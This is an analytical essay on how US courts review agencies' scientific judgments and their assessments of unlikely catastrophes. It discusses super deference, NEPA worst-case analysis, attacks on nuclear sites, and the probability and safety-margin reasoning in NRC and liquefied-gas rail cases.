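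Elliott also thinks that the doctrine encourages agencies to hide their reasons. If courts accept scientific explanations more readily, an agency's lawyers will write scientific explanations for decisions that officials made on other grounds. As the EPA's general counsel from 1989 to 1991, he saw that the lawyer who wrote the official explanation was almost never in the room when the agency's head made the final decision. A court may therefore defer to scientific expertise even when the agency's own scientists disagreed with the outcome. Elliott wants judges to review decisions at the frontiers of science more closely, because policy plays a larger part when there is little evidence, and because a clear record helps others revisit the decision when the science changes.

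Elliott goes too far in calling the remark unnecessary, since O'Connor listed it among three "particularly important" factors and said that all three guided the ruling. His claim that lower courts ignored its limits is better supported. In 2021 he asked the Supreme Court to clarify the remark, and in 2025 Kavanaugh's opinion made it broader. *Hayward* shows that "no look" review happens, but not how common it is. Elliott himself thinks that judges do it less than they did in the 1980s.

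Meazell (2011), in *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review*, warned, in a passage that Elliott quotes, that agencies would have an incentive to emphasize the science and not identify the policy decisions that fill its gaps. She thought judges could be useful because they are generalists, since an explanation they can follow is one that Congress and the public can follow too. She also found that the extreme deference of the early years had become more measured. Adler (2022), in *Super Deference and Heightened Security*, would withhold the extra deference when an agency's action restricts fundamental rights.

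Fisher and colleagues read all 15 cases in which challengers had disputed the science behind the EPA's national limits on common air pollutants, to see how judges handled the disputes. In the early cases, judges had no clear way to assess the science. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit let the EPA weaken its ozone limit against the advice of its scientific advisers, reasoning that the experts' disagreement showed the matter was uncertain. By 2009 the same court was less easily satisfied, and it sent back a limit on fine particles because the EPA had not adequately explained why it set aside a study of children's health.

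Meanwhile, from 2006, the EPA separated the review of studies, the risk assessment and the policy options into different reports, and opened each one to public comment and expert review. It also published rules for weighing evidence, which generally gave the most weight to controlled experiments on people. Judges could then hold the agency to its own rules without inventing any. The EPA still won most of the later cases, which is compatible with close review, because an agency that explains its decisions well should usually win.

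This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The air program is one of the best in government at using science, as Fisher and colleagues say, and the D.C. Circuit reviews its standards repeatedly. One of the three researchers worked at the EPA. They first coded the cases by type of argument and found no pattern, and their account of gradual improvement came from a third reading. That account may well be right, but another reader could have sorted the 15 cases differently. It also doesn't contradict Elliott, because a court that sees a radiation model only once may approve it without much scrutiny, even if a court that has reviewed air standards for forty years can do what Leventhal hoped for.

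### When the evidence supports neither answer

Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, first published in 2015, considers what a court should do when an agency must decide under deep uncertainty. The agency may have no first-order reason, which is a reason to prefer one option over another, but still have a second-order reason, which is a reason to choose something, whichever option it is. He argues that the agency can then rationally choose by flipping a coin, and that a court demanding a better explanation is asking for one the agency cannot give.

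Vermeule's clearest example is the flat-tailed horned lizard. The Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether to list it as a threatened species, and the law limited how long he could wait for better data. Scientists had discredited the old method of estimating its numbers by counting droppings. A newer method, marking captured lizards and checking how many were caught again, had not yet produced reliable results. The Secretary found that the lizards were surviving across most of their range. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit rejected this finding because a lack of evidence that the lizards were declining did not show that they were surviving.

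Vermeule replies that the evidence didn't support the opposite finding any better, so a court could have struck down either one. He treats this symmetry as a sign that no reason remains for choosing one finding over the other. Persistent disagreement among experts is another sign, though not a reliable one. He thinks a tie should go to the agency because challengers have the burden of proof. Judge Noonan made this point in his dissent: "In a guessing contest one might defer to the government umpire."

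The argument also covers how cautious an agency should be. In one standard model of choice under uncertainty, the decision maker picks a level of pessimism, α, between 0 and 1. An option's score is α times its worst outcome plus (1 − α) times its best. Suppose licensing a plant would gain 100 at best and lose 400 at worst, and refusing the license would change nothing. The license scores 100 − 500α and refusal scores 0, so an agency with an α of 0.1 grants the license and one with an α of 0.3 refuses it, even with the same evidence. Vermeule concludes that judges should not require agencies to decide by the worst case unless a statute does. There may be a worst case on each side, since drastic cuts to economic activity could cause a disaster too.

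This works for a true tie, but true ties are probably rare. The government can cancel a mistaken listing but can't reverse an extinction, which is a first-order reason to list the lizard even if nobody can count it. Another official might give more weight to the cost of protecting a species that doesn't need it. A court has no good basis for ranking those concerns, and Vermeule is right that it shouldn't try, but it can still ask the Secretary which one prevailed. In this case, the Secretary had presented a guess as a finding. If courts accept that, agencies have good reason to present their choices as science.

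*Baltimore Gas* supports Vermeule less than he suggests. He praises the justices for leaving an optimistic assumption alone, but the Commission had studied how a repository might fail, and NRDC did not dispute that success was likely. The assumption was a reasoned but very uncertain forecast, not a coin flip. In *Judulang v. Holder*, an immigration case, Justice Kagan wrote that if an agency made policy by flipping a coin, "we would reverse the policy in an instant." Vermeule thinks it is unclear whether this applies where no better method exists.

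Courts must also decide when an agency may stop looking for evidence. Vermeule would let judges require more research where experience shows that it is likely to be useful. At the frontiers of knowledge, nobody knows how useful another study would be, and finding out would itself take research, so the agency has to stop somewhere. That is a fair limit on what courts can demand, but the agency should still admit what it does not know. One question, raised in a Jotwell review of the article, is whether open admissions of arbitrariness would themselves do harm. They might embarrass an agency, but they would also show Congress and the public which decisions rest on a value judgment. Under this approach, the Secretary would still have lost the lizard case, but could then have made the same decision again with an honest explanation.

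## Which unlikely or catastrophic harms must be assessed

An agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of a problem, but no agency can study every possible disaster. Courts therefore have to decide when a harm is so unlikely, or so loosely connected to the agency's decision, that the agency may leave it out. Most of the rulings concern NEPA. For several years, a federal regulation required agencies that lacked important information to describe the worst case. Later rules require less, but agencies must still consider some very unlikely catastrophes.

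### The worst-case rule

The regulation came from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office that NEPA created to oversee the statute. President Carter told CEQ in 1977 to write rules that would bind every agency, and it issued them in November 1978. The regulation required an agency to obtain any missing information that was essential to its choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. If the cost was too high, or if nobody knew how to get important information, the agency could still go ahead, but it had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and publish a "worst case analysis" that indicated how probable that case was.

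In 1980 the Army Corps of Engineers issued permits for an oil port inside Galveston Bay, Texas. Tankers averaging 50,000 tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay, and the new port would admit supertankers of up to 320,000 tons. The bay is a nursery for fish, and 98% of the state's commercial fishing depended on species that spend part of their lives there. The Sierra Club wanted the Corps to study what would happen if a supertanker spilled its entire cargo. The Corps had modeled only the first 24 hours of an average spill, yet it concluded in its environmental impact statement that any substantial spill would have a minor effect on the bay as a whole.

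In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the trial judge upheld the EIS and dismissed the spill analysis that the Sierra Club wanted as "guesswork", since nobody could model such a large spill beyond the first day. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the regulation was written for exactly this situation, in which important information was beyond the state of the art. It also held that the Corps could not omit the spill for being improbable, because the regulation required the agency to state the probability alongside the consequences. The court did not expect precision. The Corps could project the spill's effects from what it knew about tides and currents in the bay, and could then still issue the same permits.

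The Corps had published its draft study about three months before the rule took effect, so the rule might not have applied. But the Corps had chosen to follow the rule anyway, so the judges held the Corps to it.

### From the worst case to credible evidence

Environmental groups soon used the rule to block herbicide spraying on public land in the Pacific Northwest. In one case, the Ninth Circuit required the Bureau of Land Management to consider the possibility that any exposure might cause cancer, although the bureau had found no credible data showing that very low doses were dangerous. Officials complained that the inquiry had no limit, because anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. CEQ first proposed letting agencies ignore very unlikely events, even those with major impacts, but withdrew the proposal in 1984 after strong criticism.

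In 1986 CEQ replaced the rule. An agency that could not obtain important information now had to summarize the "existing credible scientific evidence" and evaluate the possible impacts with methods that scientists generally accept. The new rule still covered catastrophes. It applied to potentially catastrophic impacts "even if their probability of occurrence is low", on three conditions:

- Credible scientific evidence supports the analysis.
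- The analysis is not based on "pure conjecture".
- The analysis is within the "rule of reason", the courts' phrase for not demanding work that is impossible or pointless.

While CEQ was still considering the change, Rosenbaum (1985) argued in *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule* that the critics had exaggerated the problem, because no court had read the old rule as requiring the single worst thing imaginable. He thought the new test could exclude sensible precautions that have no scientific evidence behind them. For example, if a power line will expose many people to a form of radiation that nobody has studied, an official might reasonably plan some health monitoring. He also noted that the new wording would shift power to agencies, because judging whether evidence is credible looks like a scientific task, and courts usually defer to agencies on those.

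Rosenbaum's objection is strongest for new things, because there is little evidence about a danger that nobody has investigated. But if an expert's reasoned opinion counts as evidence even when it has little support, the two rules don't differ much.

### A ski resort and a herd of deer

The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State, with room for 8,200 skiers at a time. The state's game department feared that development around the resort could cut a herd of more than 30,000 mule deer by over half. The Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15%, but it described the state's view in its EIS and acknowledged that the effects of private building were hard to predict. The Ninth Circuit held that if the Service could not get adequate information about the deer, it had to analyze the worst case. CEQ had repealed its worst-case rule by then, but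 the judges thought the rule had only codified what earlier court decisions required.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Justice Stevens wrote that the earlier cases had required agencies to describe environmental impacts despite substantial uncertainty, but not through a worst-case analysis. NEPA did not require one either. CEQ's new regulation deserved deference because CEQ had good reasons for the change, including a concern that highly speculative harms were distorting decisions. The Forest Service could even have accepted the loss of the entire herd, provided it had studied the matter properly first.

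Under the ruling, agencies no longer had to imagine a worst case, but they still had to consider unlikely disasters. Stevens quoted CEQ's explanation that the new regulation kept the duty to describe "a remote, but potentially severe impact".

The supertanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil five weeks before the *Robertson* decision, a coincidence that *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* calls ironic. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in 2010, Houck (2010) argued in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* that three existing laws should have led to measures to prevent and cope with the accident. Neither accident proves that the old worst-case rule would have helped, because an agency could describe a terrible spill, call it improbable and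 approve the project anyway. The description would have been more useful for choosing cleanup equipment than for deciding whether to approve the project.

### After the regulations went

The 1986 test no longer binds the whole government. In 2023 Congress amended NEPA to require an EIS when an action would have a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. CEQ then removed all its NEPA regulations, effective April 11, 2025, and told agencies to write or revise their own procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service. Several agencies did so in July 2025. The 2023 amendments did not add the old regulation's explanation that "reasonably foreseeable" can include a catastrophe with a low probability.

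Agencies still may not ignore catastrophes, because the duty to describe serious impacts under uncertainty predates the regulations. An agency whose new procedures keep the 1986 wording will probably have to follow it, just as the Corps in Galveston had to follow the rule it had adopted. If an agency drops the wording, challengers will have to rely on the statute and the older cases, and under *Seven County* judges must now defer to agencies on how wide a range of impacts to consider.

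### How remote is too remote

The older cases excuse agencies from studying "remote and highly speculative" consequences. A harm can be remote because it is unlikely or because it is only loosely connected to the agency's action. It is speculative if there is little evidence for it. A meteor strike on a reactor is very unlikely, but it is not speculative, because we know roughly how often meteors fall.

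The usual starting point for unlikely harms is *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975). The D.C. Circuit let nuclear regulators give little attention to the most severe class of reactor accident, for which the odds ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. It held that an agency should consider the probability of a harm as well as its consequences. Courts have not turned these figures into a cutoff, and they would make a poor one, because the range includes risks that most people would want to know about. If these were annual odds for a single reactor, and 100 reactors ran for 40 years, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 4% at one in 100,000 and 0.0004% at one in a billion.

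A cutoff based only on probability also ignores the size of the harm. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency may find no significant impact if the combination of probability and harm is small enough. In the gas-train case, the same court faulted an agency for not writing an EIS, even though the agency considered a serious accident improbable.

*No GWEN Alliance v. Aldridge* (1988) concerned an emergency radio network that the Air Force was building for use in a nuclear war. Opponents argued that the Air Force should study the environmental effects of nuclear war because the network would make such a war more likely and would be one of the first targets. The Ninth Circuit found both links between the network and nuclear war too remote and speculative.

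### Attacks on nuclear sites

Courts have disagreed about what "remote" means when the harm is a terrorist attack. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a California utility applied to store used fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. A local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study the environmental effects of an attack on the casks. The Commission refused, saying that an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA no longer required worst-case analysis, and that security was unsuitable for a public process.

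The Ninth Circuit rejected all of these reasons in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The Commission had declared terrorist attacks remote as a matter of law without answering Mothers for Peace's claims that the casks would attract attackers, even though it was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat. The Commission was right that *Robertson* had ended the requirement for worst-case analysis, but the group wanted a study of the likely range of damage from an attack, and a successful attack is not necessarily the worst one possible. Secrecy could justify changing the procedure, for example by withholding the results, but not skipping the study.

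The point about the security review is less convincing than it first appears, because governments prepare for many events they consider unlikely. The radio network in the 1988 case was a preparation for nuclear war. If taking precautions showed that a danger was too serious to leave out of an assessment, that case should have gone the other way. Such a rule would also give agencies a reason to take fewer precautions.

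New Jersey had made a similar demand in 2005, when the Oyster Creek nuclear plant applied to run for another 20 years. The state wanted a study of an aircraft attack, but it lost in the Third Circuit in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). The court openly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit and asked whether there was a "reasonably close causal relationship" between renewing the license and the damage from an attack. The Supreme Court had used this test in a 1983 case in which residents near the Three Mile Island plant wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of restarting a reactor there after an accident.

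At Oyster Creek, the harm would have required a crime by a third party and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing terrorism. The Commission had no authority over the airspace above the plant. The judges concluded that the causal chain between the Commission's decision and the harm was too long to require an assessment, and suggested that an agency's duty under NEPA extends roughly as far as its control. They also noted that Diablo Canyon, unlike Oyster Creek, involved a new facility.

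Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called this treatment of causation troubling because the court had not considered what NEPA is for. The judges did discuss the statute's aims when they described earlier cases. A better objection is that the Commission can influence how much radiation escapes if an airplane hits, even though it can't stop the airplane. During the Diablo Canyon review, California's energy commission had asked about the spacing of the casks and about shielding them with earth banks. A nuclear regulator can decide both matters, and a study of attacks would help it do so. The Third Circuit's test works better for harms that the agency can neither prevent nor reduce.

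*Seven County* probably supports the Third Circuit's position, because it also ties an agency's duty to what the agency regulates. But the case mainly concerned separate projects, such as oil wells, whereas an attack on a reactor releases radiation from the facility the agency licensed.

The split has mattered less in practice than in theory. After losing in 2006, the Commission wrote a supplementary assessment. The Mothers for Peace challenged it and asked for a closed hearing where they could see sensitive security information, but they lost on both points in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the same court applied the 2006 ruling to the redevelopment of a Navy site in downtown San Diego and upheld the government's study. An agency in the western states has to address a plausible attack, but a fairly modest document is often enough.

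### Harms that nobody can put a number on

The Commission had argued that studying an attack would be meaningless because its likelihood was "not quantifiable". The likelihood of many catastrophic events can't be quantified, so accepting this argument would let agencies leave out the dangers they understood least.

The Ninth Circuit answered that an agency doesn't need to know the probability of an attack to examine how attackers might get in, what weapons they might use, and how much radiation each kind of damage would release. The Commission's own 1983 proposed policy on severe accidents had recommended a similar approach for causes with little data, including sabotage, in which experts could give subjective probabilities or simply describe how an accident might unfold.

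The Third Circuit agreed that an agency cannot avoid NEPA's requirements merely by asserting that a risk is unquantifiable, but the courts disagree about who must show that a useful study is possible. The Third Circuit placed that burden on the challenger, who must show that the agency could evaluate the risk more meaningfully than it already has, and New Jersey had not done so.

Both sides of that disagreement have a point, since an agency can hardly prove that no useful method exists, and an outsider may not know what the agency can do, especially if the relevant work is secret. A fair compromise would require the challenger to name a method, perhaps one the agency uses elsewhere, and then require the agency to explain why that method would not work here.

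The Third Circuit also accepted the Commission's general study of all nuclear plants in place of a separate study of attacks. In the general study, the Commission had written that it could not accurately quantify the threat of sabotage but considered the risk small, and expected the damage to be no worse than that from a severe accident. That comparison limits how bad an attack could be but does not show how often attacks will happen. Engineers can estimate the chance that a pump and its backup both fail, but the chance of an attack depends on the attackers' intentions. An agency that calls severe accidents acceptable because they are rare therefore needs another reason for saying the same about attacks.

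### The first engineered bacteria outdoors

A new technology has no accident record. In 1983 three environmental groups and two individuals sued officials responsible for genetic engineering, including those at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH had approved a University of California experiment with bacteria altered to protect plants from frost. It would have been the first deliberate release of such organisms into the open environment.

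The D.C. Circuit decided the appeal in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Judge Skelly Wright cited a congressional report that described the danger as a "low probability, high consequence risk". He also pointed out that NEPA lists "new and expanding technological advances" among the activities that can threaten the environment. The court stopped the experiment until NIH completed a proper environmental assessment, but it did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. The trial judge had also barred NIH from approving any other release of this kind, and the appeals court lifted that ban as too broad.

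NIH had to assess the danger despite its low probability, because nobody had yet done the work that would justify calling it insignificant. A later decision, *Sierra Club v. Watkins*, cites the NIH case to show that an EIS may be necessary when an agency cannot rule out an identified danger. This standard is more reasonable when the danger has a known mechanism, as it does here, since living bacteria can multiply and spread beyond the field where a scientist puts them. It would be impossible to meet for every danger someone could imagine, because nobody can prove that a new organism is harmless.

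The research continued despite the requirement. In March 1986 a federal trial court upheld an EPA permit for testing altered bacteria (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986), and the first approved field test began in 1987. The lawsuit caused only part of the delay, because a California county had also blocked a planned test, which then had to move elsewhere.

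## Whether the probability estimate holds up

Agencies assessing a possible catastrophe usually conclude that it is too unlikely to matter much. Judges cannot recalculate the probability, but they can check whether the agency's evidence supports its conclusion. Four D.C. Circuit decisions from 2012 to 2026 show how. Three concern the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which lost the first case, redid its analysis and won the other two. The fourth concerns trains that carry liquefied gas.

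### Leaks that had done little harm so far

Reactor operators keep used fuel in pools of water for at least five years while it cools. They can then move it into dry casks of steel and concrete, but most of it stays in the pools because the United States has no permanent repository. From 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on a general finding about this waste, the Waste Confidence Decision, which covered the risk of storing fuel at reactor sites and the chance that a repository would open. Nobody could reopen the finding when the Commission licensed a particular reactor. The Commission updated it in 2010 after a short environmental assessment found no significant impact.

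In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit canceled the update. The Commission had not studied what would happen if no repository ever opened. It had considered how likely a fuel-pool fire was, but not how much harm one would do. It had also dismissed the danger of leaks because earlier leaks had caused little harm and it had a monitoring and compliance program to guard against deteriorating pools.

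Neither reason satisfied the judges. The Commission was allowing for extra years of storage, and past leaks do not show how an older pool will behave. The lack of harm so far might also reflect the features of particular sites or "sheer luck". The compliance program was "in no way sufficient to support a scientific finding" that later leaks would be harmless, a passage the D.C. Circuit quoted again in 2026. Such a program sets out what operators must do about leaks, but it doesn't estimate how often the pools will leak anyway or where the water will go.

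The error about fires was simpler. As in the 1975 case on reactor accidents, the Commission had to weigh both the probability of a fire and the consequences of one. It could have left out the consequences only if a fire was so improbable that it counted as remote and speculative.

### The second attempt

After the ruling, the Commission held back final reactor licenses and finished a full environmental impact statement in 2014. Several states, a Native American community and environmental groups challenged the statement, but the D.C. Circuit rejected all their arguments in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). The panel included Judge Kavanaugh, who later wrote the opinion in *Seven County*.

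The states complained, correctly, that the Commission had not used bounding estimates, which are deliberately high so that the true risk stays below them despite uncertainty. The Commission's earthquake data for pool fires covered only about 70% of reactor sites. Its accident figures came from two plants, one in Virginia with 300 people per square mile nearby and one near Lake Michigan with 860. The Commission admitted that its data reached only the 90th percentile of population density and that an accident at a more crowded site could be worse. For leaks, it had chosen specific "low" values without estimating how far off they might be.

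The judges accepted the study anyway. A general study has to be "thorough and comprehensive" but doesn't have to be perfect, and the Commission had explained what might make the risk at other plants higher or lower. Anyone who thinks a particular plant is unusual can ask the Commission to waive the general finding for that plant, and can go to court if it refuses.

An agency can therefore use realistic numbers rather than the highest plausible ones if it admits where they might be too low. That seems reasonable for a nationwide study. But the neighbors of an unusual plant then have to find the evidence that it is unusual, even though the Commission and the plant's owner know far more about it.

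The Commission had improved its work on leaks the most. It had now analyzed how water could escape and travel through the ground, what harm it would do, and what would happen if a leak went undetected for a long time. The states objected that the Commission was still relying on its monitoring rules, but it treated them as only one consideration, since monitoring makes it more likely that someone will notice a large, sudden leak. The Commission's safeguards now supported an analysis, whereas in 2012 it had offered them in place of one.

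Two other parts of the study are less convincing. The Commission described the probability that a repository will never open but did not quantify it. The court allowed this because the Commission's rules let it describe what it cannot quantify, and because NRDC, which raised the objection, suggested no other method. The Commission also assumed that someone will look after the waste forever. It accepted that losing this oversight, which it called "institutional controls", would be catastrophic, but considered the chance remote, partly because storage sites are highly visible and a government is unlikely to abandon them. The court found the assumption reasonable and necessary.

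Predicting the effects of stored waste may well require an assumption about who is watching it. But a risk that is remote in any one year can become likely over a long enough period, and spent fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. If the annual chance of losing control of a site were one in 1,000, the chance of losing it within 1,000 years would be about 63%. The visibility of the sites is a good reason to expect control to last for the next century, but a weak reason to expect it to last for the next millennium. The court did not ask which period the Commission had in mind.

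### Eighty cars of liquefied gas

*Sierra Club v. DOT* (2025) concerned a federal plan to let railroads carry liquefied natural gas, which is methane cooled to −260°F, in the DOT-113, a tank car with one tank inside another. If the gas escapes, it can burn at more than 2,400°F, or it can spread along the ground as a freezing cloud that catches fire later. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, acknowledged that an accident could have serious consequences, but decided in 2020 that it did not need to write an environmental impact statement. It said the probability of an accident was low and the car had an "excellent safety record" over 50 years.

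The D.C. Circuit recounted details that made the record less impressive. Between 1980 and 2017, 14 incidents damaged DOT-113 cars, and the cars lost cargo in six of them, or 43%. In three of those six, both tanks broke, and in the other three, valves or fittings failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, told the department that the record of fourteen incidents was not compelling because so few of the cars were in use. That number would be reassuring in an enormous fleet but could mean a high accident rate in a small one. The department's evidence also showed only how the cars had held up once a train derailed, not how often trains would derail.

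Railroads had no experience running long trains of these cars. They had used the cars for substances such as ethylene and argon, but in much smaller quantities than the rule allowed for natural gas. The rule set no limit on the number of gas cars in a train, and one company was considering trains of 80.

Two accidents showed what could happen even with a few cars. In Moran, Kansas, in 2011, a train going 46 miles per hour braked suddenly for a broken rail, and three cars of ethylene derailed. Two broke open and burned. The third vented gas, which caught fire from the car next to it, and emergency crews had to breach the third car to burn off its contents. In Mer Rouge, Louisiana, in 2014, a derailed car broke open and released argon, which does not burn. Nobody was hurt in either accident.

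The department had tried to make the cars stronger by requiring an outer tank of tougher steel, 9/16 of an inch thick instead of 7/16. When it compared three similar derailments, the thicker cars had 62% to 69% fewer punctures, but a quarter of the thicker cars still broke open. If every derailed car had a 25% chance of breaking open, independently of the others, there would be a 56% chance that neither of two derailed cars broke. With 20 derailed cars, the chance that none broke would be about 0.3%, and on average five would break. The real figures would differ, because cars in the same train do not fail independently, but a good record with two or three cars clearly does not carry over to a train of 80.

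The court agreed that the probability of an accident might be low, but found that this did not excuse the department from writing an EIS. Two breaches within four years meant that a third was not a remote possibility, and the effects could be "dire, if not cataclysmic".

The choice of four years makes breaches look more frequent than they were. The department counted three breaches in 38 years, or about one every 13 years. The conclusion holds on either figure because both are far above the odds in the 1975 reactor case, which the court cited as an example of a remote risk.

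The court also found that the safeguards did not justify the rule. The speed limit of 50 miles per hour was voluntary and applied only to trains with at least 20 carloads of hazardous material, and the cars in Kansas had broken open at a lower speed. The department had also never explained why thicker tanks were sufficient. The court canceled the rule but took no position on how safe gas trains would have to be.

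*Seven County* was decided four months later, and judges might now give the department more room to decide what counts as significant. The department's main error would probably still matter, because it never connected its record of small shipments to the long trains it was about to allow.

### Reactors that run for eighty years

American reactors start with a license of up to 40 years, which the Commission can extend by up to 20 years at a time. At the end of 2024, 94 commercial reactors were operating, and 85 had at least one extension. The Commission published a general environmental study of these extensions in 1996 and revised it in 2013, but ruled in 2022 that the study covered only a reactor's first extension. In 2024 it finished a new version that covers reactors running for up to 80 years.

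The Commission found that severe accidents, in which the reactor's core is substantially damaged, have a "small" environmental impact at every plant. It measured impact by "probability-weighted consequences", the harm from an accident multiplied by its probability. An accident could be disastrous, but the Commission considered it so improbable that the product was small.

Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club argued that the Commission had ignored how aging equipment and climate change make accidents more likely. Their *Petitioners’ Final Opening Brief* (Curran and Leary, 2025) cited a 2014 report in which the Commission and the Department of Energy listed gaps in what they knew about aging. Radiation gradually makes a reactor's steel vessel brittle, but data on very long exposures were sparse or nonexistent. Experts also disagreed about why some metal parts inside the vessel crack.

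The brief's examples of climate risk included the Oconee reactors, downstream of two large dams in South Carolina, and Turkey Point, on low-lying coastal land in Florida. A windstorm had already cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, and debris then collected at the intake of the water system that cools the emergency generators.

At the October 2025 hearing, Judge Millett asked how an assessment could be reasonable if it covered past risk and not "the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025). She still joined the unanimous decision against the groups in July 2026.

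The Commission's model included equipment failures but assumed that they would happen at a constant rate as reactors aged. The Commission justified this assumption by pointing to its oversight. It cannot renew a license without reasonable assurance that the operator will manage aging, and it requires operators to keep monitoring active equipment such as valves. Judge Garcia, writing for the D.C. Circuit, distinguished this from the 2012 case, in which the Commission had offered its oversight in place of a study. Here the Commission had studied severe accidents in an appendix of more than 100 pages, and used its oversight to defend one assumption. The groups had given no concrete reason to expect the oversight to fail.

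The distinction is sensible, but it depends on how broadly a court defines the subject. If the subject is severe accidents, the Commission had a study, and its oversight supported that study. If the subject is whether equipment fails more often after 60 years, the Commission relied heavily on its programs, much as it had in 2012. The two cases are not identical, because the Commission had done more research on aging since 2014 and had revised its guidance. To apply the rule consistently, a court should still ask whether the agency has evidence that its safeguards work on the problem in dispute.

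On climate change, Garcia accepted the Commission's explanation that storms and floods generally add much less to the risk of an accident than earthquakes and fires do. It also requires plants to withstand natural disasters and said it would review its study every ten years. The Commission did not have to model future storms when it had good reason to think they would not change the result. Beyond Nuclear's *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing* (2026) called the ruling a "shocking disregard" for worsening weather.

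This is a looser version of the rule that an agency must look ahead. The Commission had to assess accidents over the coming decades, but it could use current data for a factor it expected to matter little. The court allowed this mainly because the Commission's safety margin was large.

### Working out the margin

In 1996 the Commission used bounding estimates for the harm from severe accidents and judged the impact small even at those values. Its newer estimates were about 120 times lower on average. The argument was that even if the Commission had left something out, the risk would have to rise enormously to reach a level it had already found to be small.

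The Commission described the change as a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", but a risk cannot fall by more than 100%. A 120-fold fall is a decrease of about 99%. The larger figure makes sense only as an increase, since the newer estimate would have to rise by 11,900% to return to the 1996 value. Garcia quoted the mistaken phrase, but elsewhere correctly used "10,000 percent" for the size of the increase that the margin could absorb.

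The Commission expected other factors to raise the risk four- or fivefold, which reduces that margin from a factor of 120 to a factor of 30 or 24. The court took account of these factors when it discussed aging, but when it discussed climate change, it compared the effect of storms with the full margin of more than 10,000%. The remaining margin could absorb an increase of only 2,300% to 2,900%. Using the smaller margin probably wouldn't have changed the result, because nobody had offered an estimate of how much climate change would raise the risk.

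More importantly, aging and climate change both reduce the same margin. If aging tripled the risk and worse storms tripled it again, the risk would be nine times as high, and a margin of 24 would shrink to less than 3. Nobody has shown that either effect is that large. Still, an agency that relies on a margin should test the combined effect of everything it left out, because omissions that each look harmless can together use up the margin.

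Curran and Leary objected that the Commission had never shown that it meant the margin to cover climate change. The Commission's intention matters little, because a margin absorbs an error whatever its cause. Their stronger point was that the margin already had to cover several other things.

The average also hides large differences between plants. An appendix to the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* compares each plant's 1996 bound with a newer estimate that includes all the hazards the Commission counted. Both figures measure the total expected radiation dose to the surrounding population. The last column here divides the 1996 bound by the newer estimate.

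| Plant | 1996 bound (person-rem per reactor-year) | Newer estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterford 3, Louisiana | 477 | 61.0 | 8 |
| Seabrook, New Hampshire | 819 | 79.4 | 10 |
| Palo Verde, Arizona | 369 | 34.0 | 11 |
| Catawba, South Carolina | 1,880 | 31.4 | 60 |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 4,010 | 3.8 | 1,055 |

If the four- or fivefold increase applied in full at Waterford 3 in Louisiana, and the plant's own estimate included none of it, the margin there would be only 1.6 to 2. The smallest margin matters more than the average because the Commission's finding covers every plant, and a wide margin at a plant in Pennsylvania does not protect people in Louisiana. The appendix is not entirely reliable on the plants' margins. Its text gives the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania a margin of only 7, using an analysis from 1989, but the figures in its table imply about 92.

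These estimates have also tended to rise as the models improved. Newer fire models, which cover about three-quarters of American reactors, put the frequency of core damage from fire at an average of 2.5 times the earlier figure. The estimate barely changed at Waterford 3 but rose about 18-fold at Palo Verde, which had one of the smaller margins. Even that increase would not necessarily exhaust the margin, because fire is only one cause of accidents. Newer earthquake models gave figures about 70% higher on average, but they cover only a third of reactors, which the Commission had picked because their earthquake risk might be significant. The NRC staff concluded that the margin was large enough to cover both increases, and noted that many operators had since modified their plants to reduce the risk of fire.

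### What a margin cannot absorb

A margin protects against errors in the numbers that go into a model. It gives much less protection if the model leaves out an important way for an accident to happen. Suppose that a model puts the annual chance of an accident at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 51 in a million:

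0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 51/1,000,000

That is 51 times the model's estimate, so a margin of 24 or 30 would not cover it. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining the model's inputs would hardly help.

The windstorm in Iowa shows one way an estimate can be far too low. Suppose a plant has a one-in-100 chance of losing outside power in a given year, and its emergency generators have a one-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. But if a single storm cuts the power and clogs the generators' cooling water, the chance of both could be close to one in 100. An analyst who wrongly treated the failures as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of up to 100, and a 24-fold margin would not cover an error that large.

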